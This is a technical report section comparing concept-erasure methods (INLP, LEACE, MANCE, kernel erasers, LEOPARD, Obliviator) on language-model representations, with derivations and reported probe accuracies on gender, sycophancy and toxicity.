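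For example, take two equally common classes in a plane. Within each class the variance is 1 along the horizontal axis and 9 along the vertical axis, and the means differ by $\delta = (2, 2)$.

1. The best classifier points along $(9, 1)$, which is 39 degrees away from $\delta$. In units of standard deviation the means are $\sqrt{4/1 + 4/9} = 2.11$ apart, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1.05)$, or 85 per cent.
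2. One INLP round deletes $(9,1)$ and leaves the line along $(-1, 9)$. The means still differ by 1.77 on this line, where the standard deviation is 2.98. A new classifier is right 62 per cent of the time.
3. A second round deletes that line too, and nothing remains of the plane.

Mean projection deletes $\delta$ itself, leaving a line on which the two classes have the same mean and variance. Accuracy then falls to 50 per cent for every classifier, linear or not.

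The same reasoning gives the number of rounds in general, by a derivation original to this report. In round $k$ the classifier solves the original problem within the space that remains, so its direction $a_k$ satisfies

$$\Sigma\, a_k = \delta + (\text{a combination of } a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ at each round shows that the first $k$ directions span the same space as $\Sigma^{-1}\delta, \Sigma^{-2}\delta, \dots, \Sigma^{-k}\delta$. INLP finishes when this space contains $\delta$, which takes exactly $m$ rounds, where $m$ is the number of different variances among the principal axes along which the means differ. In the example, $m$ is 2. In BERT's 768 dimensions, it could be as high as 768, even for a concept with a single direction. Real runs stop earlier, once accuracy is close to guessing.

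Superposition can raise this count, since features that overlap with the concept's direction make the variance uneven. But the two axes in the example, which give a count of two, could equally be perpendicular features that don't interfere with each other. Superposition can also leave the count at one. If $n$ features vary independently within each class, all with variance $v$, and their unit directions spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, then $\Sigma = v\,(n/d)\,I$. The classifier then points exactly along $\delta$, so one round is enough even with 10,000 superposed features.

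Jin and colleagues prove a related result for the vector $(S + aN,\; N)$, where $S$ and $N$ are independent normal variables and the class is the sign of $S$. The feature $S$ has the direction $(1, 0)$ and $N$ has the direction $(a, 1)$, so $a$ controls how much they overlap. A least-squares version of INLP takes one round if $a$ is zero and two rounds otherwise. But changing $a$ only mixes the two entries reversibly, and a suitable slanted projection always erases the class by removing one dimension.

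In a larger test, the concept occupied two of eight dimensions. Deleting one direction at a time removed it in two rounds in the original coordinates. After each of 200 reversible coordinate changes that stretched some directions more than others, removing it took eight rounds, one for every dimension. When the procedure measured angles using the data's covariance, much as LEACE does, it took two rounds every time.

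### What researchers read into the counts

A high round count does not necessarily show that a concept is spread over many dimensions, although it once seemed to. In an early experiment with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, deleting one gender classifier's direction between two middle layers reduced a new classifier's accuracy only from 95 to 90 per cent, but deleting a single direction chosen by RLACE reduced it to about 50 per cent. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6. After the RLACE edit, GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" belonged, while the other edit barely changed its output.

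INLP and RLACE share a first author, who was surprised too. RLACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. The proof works for erasers that target correlation or explained variance, but it fails for classification. The author added that INLP needs many rounds even on its training data, so sampling error cannot be the only reason.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* offers a geometric explanation. INLP's original experiments mostly used support vector machines, which place the boundary in the widest gap between two classes. When the classes are separable, only the points nearest the gap determine its direction. The many points deeper inside each class have no influence, so they can remain well separated after the deletion. The average counts every point. On the GloVe words, one mean projection reduced linear accuracy to 50.6 per cent, and INLP needed 14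 rounds to get there. (The average has its own weakness, since a few extreme points can pull it away from the bulk of a class.)

If later INLP rounds were removing fainter gender features, they should also leave less for a nonlinear probe to find. But a network with one hidden layer recovered the gender of 85.0 per cent of the words after 35 rounds, compared with 81.6 per cent after a single mean projection. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the small gap may be due to differences in training, but they give no sign that the 34 additional deletions helped.

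The additional rounds did change more of the nearest neighbours. Of 120 neighbours, three for each of 40 random words, mean projection changed 8 and INLP changed 43. INLP also raised the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections raised it to 0.478 on average, so the improvement came from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing remaining gender bias.

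*LEACE* reports an experiment on erasing part of speech from BERT. There are 18 classes, so each INLP round can delete 18 dimensions. After twenty rounds had deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, a linear classifier still beat guessing the most common class. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The choice of eraser also changed the conclusion about where erasure harms BERT's word predictions most, from layer 6 with INLP to layer 11 with LEACE.

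This kind of experiment, which removes a property to see whether the model needs it, is called amnesic probing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE in three cases. In two of them, random projections harmed the main task more than INLP did, so the harm from INLP was not evidence that the model used the property. Mean projection and LEACE passed this comparison with random projections in all three cases.

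Researchers still use the number of erasure rounds to measure how many dimensions a concept occupies. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) trains linear probes for quantities such as the direction of motion, deletes the directions each probe used, and counts how many probes it can train before new ones perform near chance. It concludes that physical variables require "tens of independent features". A probe for direction of motion has two outputs, the sine and cosine of the angle, so each probe counts as two dimensions.

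Jin and colleagues ran this procedure on artificial vectors with four entries, in which two dimensions were enough to determine the angle. When the entries were not mixed, it stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With $a = 1$, it accepted 5.75 rounds on average, even though they capped each run at eight. At two dimensions per round, that would be more than 11 dimensions in a space of four. They also tested V-JEPA2, a video model from Meta, on whether a hand is touching an object. Ten rounds of a scalar version reduced the AUROC to 0.60 in the model's own coordinates, but only to 0.79 after a reversible stretch of the same vectors. The number of rounds alone is weak evidence for superposition, though these results do not address the video study's other evidence for its claims about motion, including steering experiments.

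### What nonlinear rounds should do

A better experiment would repeat four steps: train a nonlinear probe, delete the direction that contributes most to its predictions, fit LEACE to what remains, and train a new probe. The calculations below, also original to this report, show how the results should differ under the two explanations.

The earlier example had ten independent hints of gender. If each round deletes one hint's direction from the original vectors and then fits LEACE again, the best possible accuracy falls as follows.

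| Hints deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy, per cent | 88.7 | 88.1 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 50.0 |

The first deletion lowers accuracy by less than a point because the remaining nine hints are nearly as informative as all ten. When two hints are left, LEACE keeps only the difference between them, which has the same distribution for both genders. By then the procedure has removed nine of the ten dimensions, eight by deleting hints and one by applying LEACE.

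Returning to the original vectors in each round matters because LEACE subtracts the average of all the hints from every entry, so each entry of an edited vector contains the total count. Without noise, deleting entries from the edited vectors would leave accuracy at 88.7 per cent until the last entry was gone.

Repeated erasure can remove correlated features in fewer rounds. If the features that reveal gender tend to occur together, a network may place them in a few shared dimensions, as the autoencoder described earlier did with the months. Deleting those dimensions removes all the features at once. The features most likely to be lost this way are those that occur with the concept, as "December" occurs with "Christmas".

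Mutually exclusive features are an exception. After LEACE erases "nurse" from 28 equally common professions, the other 27 lie at equal distances from the centre in 26 dimensions. A probe can keep distinguishing them from nurses until almost all 26 dimensions are removed.

Repeated erasure should remove a concept suddenly if its encoding is nonlinear and low-degree. In BlueDot's network, the coordinate along one axis encodes "country" in its magnitude and "food" in its sign, so deleting that axis removes both. If a concept is the product of two balanced, independent variables, deleting either variable makes the concept unpredictable from the other. A concept encoded as a distance in several dimensions survives more deletions, because each remaining dimension still carries part of the distance.

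The table collects these predictions and marks how far experiments have tested them.

| How the network stores the leftover | How leakage falls | Dimensions deleted | Other features that suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent superposed features | Slowly at first, then over many rounds (partly tested) | About one per gender-related feature, up to the whole space (untested) | Any that overlap with the deleted directions, whatever their meaning (untested) |
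| Correlated superposed features | Within a few rounds if they share a few dimensions (partly tested) | As many as the features share (untested beyond two) | Those that tend to occur with the concept (partly tested) |
| Low-degree nonlinear encoding | Suddenly, often within one or two rounds (partly tested) | No more than the code occupies (tested in BlueDot's network) | The variables that share the code, such as food (untested) |

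The test in BlueDot's network is the one described earlier, which moved every text to the same point in a plane. It checked only the network's own answers, so a newly trained probe might still find the concept. The partial tests come from experiments on language models and images.

### Moving vectors to the boundary

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, replaced INLP's linear classifier with a network that has one hidden layer. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection or IGBP, moves each vector towards the nearest place where the network is undecided. If $f(x)$ is the network's score, positive for one class and negative for the other, the edit is

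$$x \;\to\; x - \frac{f(x)}{|\nabla f(x)|^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every vector, and the edit is exactly an INLP round. For a neural network, it varies from vector to vector, so a round may not remove any dimension from the data as a whole. Rounds of IGBP therefore cannot provide values for the table's column on dimensions.

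IGBP removes much more gender information than INLP. On BERT representations of biographies, a newly trained network predicted gender with 95.8 per cent accuracy after INLP and 69.7 per cent after IGBP. Always guessing the larger group would give about 53.5 per cent. IGBP reduced the accuracy of profession prediction from 79.9 to 78.8 per cent, and INLP reduced it to 75.7.

For the tweets labelled by dialect, the results also show how the gap in sentiment accuracy between the two groups of writers changed over the rounds. The gap narrowed mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, while accuracy on sentiment, the main task, slowly declined. This resembles neither the slow start of the ten hints nor a collapse to chance. But it doesn't test the prediction, because the gap can stop changing while a probe can still predict the dialect. A test would require training a new probe after every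 round and measuring its accuracy.

### MANCE, step by step

Avitan and colleagues ran the largest test of nonlinear rounds. Their method, MANCE, rests on the idea that natural inputs occupy only a thin, curved region of the vector space, and that edits do less damage if they stay inside it. It runs for 60 rounds and trains a new MLP with 512 hidden units every eight rounds, so at most eight different probes guide the edits. In each round, it treats every vector separately:

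1. Find the nearest unedited vectors and the main directions in which they vary.
2. Compute the direction in which the probe's score changes fastest, and keep only the part that lies along those main directions, with more weight on directions of greater variation.
3. Move the vector along the result by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

Over 60 rounds, a vector can therefore move several times that distance. Like IGBP, the method moves vectors rather than deleting a fixed set of dimensions.

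The experiments cover 119 settings. Of these, 39 combine the 13 language models with gender, safety and sycophancy. The other 80 come from testing each of 40 attributes of celebrity faces twice, once with the five most correlated attributes as controls and once with the five least correlated. Each attribute's erasure target is the same in both tests, so there are only 79 distinct erasure tasks. These involve 43 concepts, three for the language models and 40 for the faces.

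The most useful result on how the concept is encoded is an ablation that adds the parts of the full method one at a time. The CovMatch step follows LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. The nonlinear rounds come last. The next section covers erasers that match more of the covariance, along with the kernel methods. Each score is the percentage accuracy of a new MLP, averaged over the 13 models.

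| Concept | Larger class | LEACE | LEACE and CovMatch | With nonlinear rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

Sycophancy behaves as a low-degree encoding should. Deleting two directions chosen by covariance removes almost everything that LEACE left, including in Mistral-7B, where accuracy drops from 92.0 to 55.1 per cent. This would not happen with many independent hints. In the ten-hint example, the two classes have identical covariances after LEACE, so CovMatch would find no difference to delete. A product is a natural way to encode sycophancy, which is a relation between a user's opinion and an answer, but a few correlated features in a shared plane would explain the result equally well. INLP removes sycophancy and LEACE does not, although Avitan and colleagues describe it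 as already solved by linear erasure.

For gender, CovMatch removes only about a quarter of the accuracy above guessing, compared with about half for safety. If a single product or one-dimensional distance carried all the leftover information, deleting the right two directions would have removed it. The gender result therefore suggests that the information is more spread out, for example across many features, many products or a distance in many dimensions.

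CovMatch may also have chosen the wrong directions, because it estimates covariances in up to 5,376 dimensions from 7,200 examples, and chance differences between the classes are largest where the vectors vary most. Avitan and colleagues report that deleting three or more directions did not reduce leakage further and began to harm the control tasks. If there were many gender features with different variances in the two classes, deleting each additional direction should have reduced leakage slightly. But poor estimates of those directions could hide this effect, so the result is only mild evidence against such features.

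The nonlinear rounds then bring all three concepts to within 0.2 points of guessing, but this result is not decisive. For each model, Avitan and colleagues report the round that did best on the test examples, among those that lowered the control-task score by no more than five points. The MLP that measures success has 128 hidden units and trains for 200 steps, so it is weaker than the probes that guide the edits. A different kind of classifier might still recover the concept, as a support vector machine did after Obliviator. And because the rounds target whatever the probe uses, they would work against hints, products and distances alike. Measuring leakage after each round could show which of these the probe used, but the published scores cover only the best round.

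Further nonlinear rounds also removed information that IGBP had missed. On the language models, the concept could still be predicted an average of 11.5 points above guessing after IGBP, and running MANCE on IGBP's output reduced this to 0.7 points. The levelling off in IGBP's fairness curve therefore does not reliably show that the information is gone.

Another ablation seems to show that repetition alone does not reduce leakage. It starts from LEACE and CovMatch and keeps the nonlinear probes, but lets the edits point in any direction. With up to five points of damage allowed, it left 10.0 points of leakage, averaged over the 32 settings where it stayed within that limit. LEACE and CovMatch without any nonlinear rounds left 8.9 points, averaged over 38 settings. Avitan and colleagues conclude that the rounds work because the edits stay within the natural region.

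Step size is another possible reason. MANCE subtracts $\lambda$ times a vector's component along the chosen direction, so $\lambda = 1$ would delete the component exactly. The unconstrained version fixes $\lambda$ at 29.3, the average value in MANCE. If it uses the same formula, it multiplies the component by $-28.3$. This makes the component larger and need not remove any information. MANCE avoids this because it limits how far each vector can move. A fair comparison would give the unconstrained version the same limit.

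The damage to other features follows the pattern predicted for correlated ones. For the face attributes, LEACE and CovMatch together lowered scores on the five least correlated controls by at most one point in 37 of 40 cases. For the five most correlated controls, the drop was that small in only 12 cases. With full MANCE, the counts were 39 and 19. One point is close to the sampling error with so few test images, but the difference between the two groups is large.

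Erasing gender does similar damage. When the full method could lower profession accuracy by at most one point, it brought the gender probe to within half a point of guessing in 3 of 13 language models. With a limit of five points, it did so in 12. But profession is a proxy for gender, so thorough erasure should lower profession accuracy under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, the controls would have to include features that overlap with gender in direction but not in meaning, and finding those requires a network whose feature directions are known.

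## What kernel and other nonlinear erasure should do under each explanation, and what it does

Kernel methods compute many nonlinear functions of each vector and erase the concept linearly from the results. If a network stores what remains of the concept after linear erasure in a simple form, such as the product of two variables, erasing from a list of products should remove it. The same procedure should remove only part of it if it is carried by many sparse features. A kernel eraser tested on gender in 2022 prevented some probes from recovering gender, but not a small neural network, and the eraser may be as much the reason as the encoding. Newer methods bring nonlinear probes close to chance, but they do so by making the vectors independent of the concept, which would work under either explanation.

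### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel is a function $\kappa(x,y)$ that measures how similar two vectors are, and that equals an inner product once a fixed map $\phi$ has carried both vectors into another space:

$$\kappa(x,y) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y).$$

The map $\phi$ is called a feature map, but its entries are fixed formulas unrelated to the features a network represents. We call the space it maps into the kernel space to avoid confusing the two.

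The polynomial kernel is $(\gamma\, x\cdot y + \alpha)^d$, where $d$ is the degree and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. For $d=2$ and vectors with two entries, the map has six coordinates:

$$\phi(x) = \left(\gamma x_1^2,\;\; \gamma x_2^2,\;\; \sqrt2\,\gamma x_1x_2,\;\; \sqrt{2\gamma\alpha}\,x_1,\;\; \sqrt{2\gamma\alpha}\,x_2,\;\; \alpha\right).$$

A linear probe in this space is a quadratic probe in the original one, so it can read an exclusive-or from the third coordinate. The Gaussian (RBF) kernel is $\exp(-\gamma|x-y|^2)$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Its kernel space has infinitely many dimensions. Many linear methods can run in such a space without computing the coordinates, because they need only inner products between data points.

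### The kernelized game, step by step

In the RLACE game, one player predicts the concept and the other deletes a direction. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* moves this game into kernel space. The researchers used the GloVe words labelled by their position between "he" and "she", and rescaled every word vector to length 1.

1. **Approximate the kernel.** An exact version of the game takes time proportional to $N^4$ for $N$ examples. With 7,350 training words, that is about $3\times10^{15}$ steps for each evaluation. The Nyström method replaces the kernel space with 1,024 numbers per word, computed from the word's similarity to a set of reference words. The inner products of these lists approximate the kernel.
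2. **Play the game.** One player fits a linear classifier for gender to the 1,024 numbers, and the other chooses a projection $P$ that deletes a single direction from them.
3. **Map back.** The result is an edited list of 1,024 numbers and not a word vector. The researchers therefore trained a network $f$, with two hidden layers, to change each word vector so that its own list comes close to the edited one. With $\tilde\phi$ for the Nyström map, the network minimizes
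$$\big|P\tilde\phi(x) - \tilde\phi(f(x))\big|^2 + \big|(I-P)\,\tilde\phi(f(x))\big|^2 .$$
The second term penalizes anything left along the deleted direction.
4. **Probe.** New classifiers try to predict gender from the vectors $f(x)$.

The experiment tested the "exhaustive RKHS hypothesis" (an RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the space a kernel defines). According to this hypothesis, there is one kernel whose space captures gender completely, so erasing gender there would prevent every nonlinear classifier from predicting it.

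Before erasure, probes with each of the kernels predicted gender with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The table shows accuracy after erasure, in per cent. The second column averages over the several settings of $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $d$ that the researchers tried.

| Kernel used for erasure | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Range over settings | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | one setting | 97 |
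| Polynomial | 59 | 49 to 93 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 49 to 89 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 62 to 88 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 49 | 97 |
| Equal mixture of kernels | 49 | one setting | 97 |

The Laplace kernel is like the Gaussian but uses the sum of absolute differences between entries. The MLP had one hidden layer and recovered gender 97 per cent of the time, whichever kernel the eraser used. Polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace probes whose kernel or settings differed from the eraser's scored between 89 and 98 per cent. Linear probes scored 54 to 65 per cent, and sigmoid probes scored 49 per cent. The researchers concluded that their results did not support the hypothesis and that exhaustive nonlinear erasure remained an open problem.

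The edits did little harm. The correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. For biographies encoded with BERT, erasure with the Gaussian kernel lowered accuracy in predicting professions from 76.9 to 74.2 per cent. A measure of how strongly male and female names are associated with science and art fell by about half, but it fell just as far with the linear kernel.

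### Why the kernel eraser failed

The researchers take the high scores of nonlinear probes after linear erasure as concrete evidence that the vectors encode gender nonlinearly. This conclusion does not follow for these words, because their labels come from a single direction.

The kernels also seem to have added no protection. After erasure with the linear kernel, the polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace probes in the transfer test scored 98, 96 and 93 per cent. After erasure with the Gaussian kernel, they scored 98, 96 and 93 per cent again. The lower scores for matching kernels may reflect weak probes. Compare two polynomial kernels of degree three that appear in the experiment, written in terms of $c = x\cdot y$:

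$$(0.05\,c + 1)^3 = 1 + 0.15\,c + 0.0075\,c^2 + 0.0001\,c^3,$$
$$(0.5\,c + 0.3)^3 = 0.03 + 0.14\,c + 0.23\,c^2 + 0.13\,c^3.$$

Both kernels can express every cubic polynomial in the vector's entries. But the first gives squares and cubes so little weight that a probe needs very large coefficients to use them, and the probes here are support vector machines, which penalize large coefficients. After erasure with the first kernel, a probe with the same kernel scored 49 per cent and a probe with the second scored 98 per cent. So a cubic polynomial still separated the classes, but the first probe did not find it. The Gaussian results fit this pattern, since the matching probe's accuracy rose from 49 to 89 per cent as $\gamma$ went from 0.1 to 0.2.

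In theory, a Gaussian kernel should be enough to erase a concept completely. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that two distributions have the same mean in its kernel space only if they are identical. If the edited word vectors of both classes had the same mean in that space, no probe of any kind could tell the classes apart. Polynomial kernels are not characteristic because they compare only moments up to their degree.

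The 2022 eraser did not reach that condition. It worked as intended in the Nyström space, where a linear classifier scored 50.59 per cent, against 50.58 for guessing the larger class. But it equalized only the class means of the edited vectors, and a nonlinear function of those vectors can still reveal the class. Akbari and colleagues make this objection to kernel erasers in general. In the earlier example, with class A at $\pm1$ and class B at $\pm3$, a Gaussian kernel maps the four points to four linearly independent vectors. Deleting the difference between the class means removes one direction, but the four points stay distinct, so a lookup table still gives the class.

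Mapping back adds a second problem, by an argument that is not in the paper. Under a Gaussian kernel $\kappa(x,x)=1$, so every $\phi(x)$ has length 1. Deleting a direction shortens any $\phi(x)$ that has a component along it, and the shortened vector is no longer the image of any word vector. For the words that the edit changed, the network can therefore only approximate a way back. Its average error, over all kernels, was 1.8 per cent of the squared length. With $\gamma=0.1$, two word vectors at right angles have a similarity of $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82, so about four fifths of the squared length is common to all words. An error of 1.8 per cent is then a tenth of the part that distinguishes one word from another.

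The Nyström approximation is a third possible cause. It represents each embedding with 1,024 numbers, so erasure can make at most 1,024 averages agree, which is not enough to make two distributions in 300 dimensions the same. With this many possible causes, we can't tell from the experiment how GloVe or BERT encodes gender.

### What each explanation predicts, degree by degree

A better-behaved eraser would still be informative if researchers could raise its degree one step at a time. A polynomial probe of degree $N$ is useless exactly when the classes share all moments up to order $N$ (Quirke and Belrose's theorem, described earlier). If what survives linear erasure is a low-degree nonlinear code, it should vanish once the eraser reaches that degree. For example, if class A sits at $\pm1$ and class B at $\pm3$, an eraser that equalizes variances multiplies A by $\sqrt5$ and B by $\sqrt5/3$.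 Both classes then sit at $\pm\sqrt5$, so no probe can tell them apart.

Sparse features can hide from low-degree erasers. Consider one number $x$ with these distributions:

| Value of $x$ | $-2$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability in class B | 0.125 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 |

In both classes, $x$ has mean zero. Its variance is 1 in class A and $0.25\times4 = 1$ in class B. The third moments are zero by symmetry, and the fourth moments are 1 in class A and 4 in class B. Because the first three moments match, linear, quadratic and cubic erasers would all leave $x$ unchanged. Its magnitude still identifies the class without error, since it is 1 in class A and 0 or 2 in class B.

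In class B, $x$ behaves like a sparse variable that is zero three quarters of the time and large otherwise. The example fits the superposition explanation. Let $f_+$ be the positive part of $x$ and $f_-$ the size of its negative part, so that $x = f_+ - f_-$. These are two features with fixed, opposite directions in a single dimension, and each averages 0.5 in class A and 0.25 in class B. They meet both of the conditions set earlier for counting a leftover as superposition. But the same values are also a nonlinear code of degree four, in which the class determines a magnitude. Both descriptions refer to the same vectors, so every eraser has the same effect under either one. Choosing between them would require a list of features fixed in advance.

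A low-degree eraser can therefore fail whether the concept is encoded in sparse features or in a high-degree code. The next table applies the rule to this example and to three from earlier sections.

| Leftover after LEACE | Lowest moment that differs | After equalizing means and covariances |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, $\pm1$ against $\pm3$ | second | chance |
| Ten independent hints of gender | third | 88.7 per cent, as before |
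| The example above | fourth | 100 per cent |
| Odd or even month on a circle | sixth | 100 per cent |

Successful erasure is also ambiguous between the two explanations. A quadratic eraser misses the ten hints only because rates of 70 and 30 per cent happen to give the same variance. If a hint appears in 10 per cent of women's biographies and 5 per cent of men's, its variance is 0.09 for women and 0.0475 for men, and an eraser that equalizes covariances would remove that difference. Realistic superposed features should therefore lose some of their information at degree two and the rest only at higher degrees, whereas a code of exactly degree two should lose all of it at degree two.

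Nobody can raise the degree very far in practice. BERT's vectors have 295,296 distinct second moments and about 76 million third moments, far more than the roughly 260,000 training biographies could determine. Characteristic kernels avoid estimating each moment separately by comparing all moments together, but they give high moments little weight when the kernel is wide. In the example above, the squared distance between the class means in Gaussian kernel space is 0.47 for $\gamma=1$ and 0.0015 for $\gamma=0.1$. Either distance is enough to detect the difference in principle, but the second is easy to miss in a finite sample.

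### Quadratic erasers

The clearest result for quadratic erasure comes from the covariance step in MANCE, which removed nearly all of the sycophancy information left after linear erasure, but only a quarter of the gender information left. We would expect this if sycophancy has a low-degree code and gender does not, subject to the reservations in the previous section.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses as a baseline MiMiC, which changes the vectors of one class so that their mean and covariance match those of another. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, new probes detected whether a prompt was toxic with 86.8 per cent accuracy before any edit and 71.3 per cent after MiMiC. The prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4 per cent accuracy, so topic could be the proxy that accounts for all the accuracy that remained. In Llama-2-7B,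 though, MiMiC raised the accuracy of new gender probes from 78.1 to 89.1 per cent.

An eraser should not be able to do that. But MiMiC is a steering method, meant to make a vector look as if its concept had a different value. These edits appear to depend on each vector's original class, so they can leave their own trace of it. Matching the means alone raised the toxicity score to 99.2 per cent, which applying the same shift to every vector could not have done. The two experiments are therefore poor tests of whether a code is quadratic.

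They do give an idea of how much accuracy is lost on other tasks. Simai and colleagues trained a profession classifier on unedited biography vectors and then applied it to steered ones. In BERT, DeepSeek and LLaMA, matching both means and covariances lowered its accuracy by four to six points more than matching means alone. Equalizing covariances changes directions all over the space, including many the classifier relies on.

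### KRaM and LEOPARD

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced KRaM, whose kernel compares concept labels instead of vectors. A neural network maps each vector to a new one, and the method measures how spread out a set of $n$ new vectors is by the number of bits needed to describe them to a precision $\epsilon$:

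$$R(Z) = \tfrac12 \log_2\det\!\left(I + \tfrac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\, ZZ^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

The rows of $Z$ are the new vectors and $d$ is their dimension. A second quantity, $R(Z\,|\,K)$, multiplies each entry of $ZZ^{\mathsf T}$ by the similarity of the two vectors' labels, which for a concept like gender is 1 within a class and 0 between classes. KRaM maximizes $R(Z\,|\,K)$ while holding $R(Z)$ near its original value. This moves members of a class apart without expanding the whole set, so the classes should end up spread over the same region. The method also works for continuous concepts, with a Gaussian kernel on the labels.

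With two classes, however, KRaM's objective depends only on each class's second moments, because the determinant splits into one factor per class and each factor depends only on the sum of $zz^{\mathsf T}$ over that class's vectors $z$. (This observation is not in the paper.) If all the women's vectors were at $+1$ and all the men's at $-1$, the objective would have the same value as if both classes were evenly mixed between the two points. Any protection beyond second moments has to come from the way the network happens to rearrange the vectors. In tests by Saillenfest and Lemberger, who reimplemented KRaM, an MLP's accuracy on gender in the BERT biographies fell to 56.4 per cent, close to the 53.5 per cent for guessing, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0 to 51.4 per cent. With a wider set of probes, Akbari and colleagues found that even the best of the older erasers they tried, KRaM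 among them, left gender accuracy 8 points above chance on the same kind of vectors.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, is an orthogonal projection, like one produced by INLP, but the dimensions to delete are chosen using a Gaussian kernel. The training loss is the squared distance between the class means in kernel space, known as the maximum mean discrepancy. It is computed on the projected vectors themselves, which avoids the mapping back from kernel space that undermined the 2022 eraser. The loss sums five Gaussian kernels of different widths to detect differences at several scales. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The better version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, because training with the kernel loss alone had difficulty removing strong linear signals.

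LEOPARD deletes whole dimensions, so it comes closer than IGBP or MANCE to measuring how many must be deleted to remove a concept, the number that would distinguish the explanations. For gender in BERT, that number is high. Accuracy at recovering gender fell steadily as LEOPARD deleted more dimensions, to 55.9 per cent with 150 of the 768 left and 54.1 per cent with 50 left. If gender were encoded as a product or distance in only a few dimensions, a few well-chosen deletions should have removed it. The result fits better with many gender-related features, or with a nonlinear code spread over many dimensions.

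It is an upper limit, though, and perhaps a loose one. The kernels' widths are set by the average distance between vectors, so directions in which the vectors vary a lot dominate the loss, and a small but informative direction may survive for a long time. A high count also doesn't imply a nonlinear code. The labels for the GloVe words come from one line, but LEOPARD still had to delete 175 of 300 dimensions to bring a two-way gender probe down to 51.8 per cent accuracy.

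### Obliviator and the independence-based autoencoder

Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, drops the restriction to projections. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. This is the sum of the squared covariances between the vectors' kernel coordinates and the labels' kernel coordinates, taken along the directions in which the two vary together. With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero only if vectors and labels are independent. The method alternates between two steps:

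1. Train a small network whose outputs have low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with the original vectors. If the researchers have labels for a task they want to keep, such as profession, they reward dependence on those too.
2. Find functions in kernel space that align the outputs with what should be kept and have zero covariance with the concept. Feed their values into the next round.

When the researchers trained a single network with the same loss, gender accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance. With repeated rounds, it reached chance on BERT in about eight minutes. The drop from 99.4 to 70 per cent took 22 seconds, while the drop from 60 per cent to chance took 324 seconds. On a BERT that had been trained further to predict professions, the drop from 63 per cent to chance took 97 per cent of the running time.

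This long tail is weak evidence for many faint features. A low-degree code should fall quickly once the eraser finds it, but the ten-hint calculation for many faint features predicts a slow start and a fast finish, the reverse of what happened. An optimizer that removes the strongest dependence first would also slow down near chance under either explanation, because little signal remains to guide it.

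The autoencoder that Simai and colleagues propose is simpler. An encoder turns each vector $X$ into a code $Z$ of 512 numbers. A decoder receives the code together with the concept label $C$ and tries to reproduce $X$. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a weight $\lambda$ times the HSIC between code and label. Since the decoder gets gender for free, the code has no need to carry it. Reconstruction is also the right measure of what the code preserves. If $Z$ is computed from $X$ and is independent of $C$, then

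$$I(X;Z) = H(X\,|\,C) - H(X\,|\,Z,C),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. The first term on the right is fixed by the data. So the code keeps the most information when the second term is zero, that is, when code and label together determine the vector.

If reconstruction is perfect, the code is perfectly independent of the concept, and the rest of the vector's content is also statistically independent of the concept, then the code is guaranteed to keep everything except the concept. The last condition fails for gender here, as it did for LEACE. Simai and colleagues therefore also ran a simulation in which they increasingly correlated one of three hidden variables with the concept. A probe for the concept stayed at chance throughout. The correlated variable gradually became harder to recover, while the other two remained almost perfectly readable.

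The table below compares the methods on the BERT biographies by the accuracy of nonlinear probes, in per cent. The first five rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The rest come from Simai and colleagues, who used deeper probes, so small differences between the two groups of rows mean little.

| Method | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
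| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, given profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |
| Autoencoder, $\lambda = 5$ | 54.7 | 72.3 |

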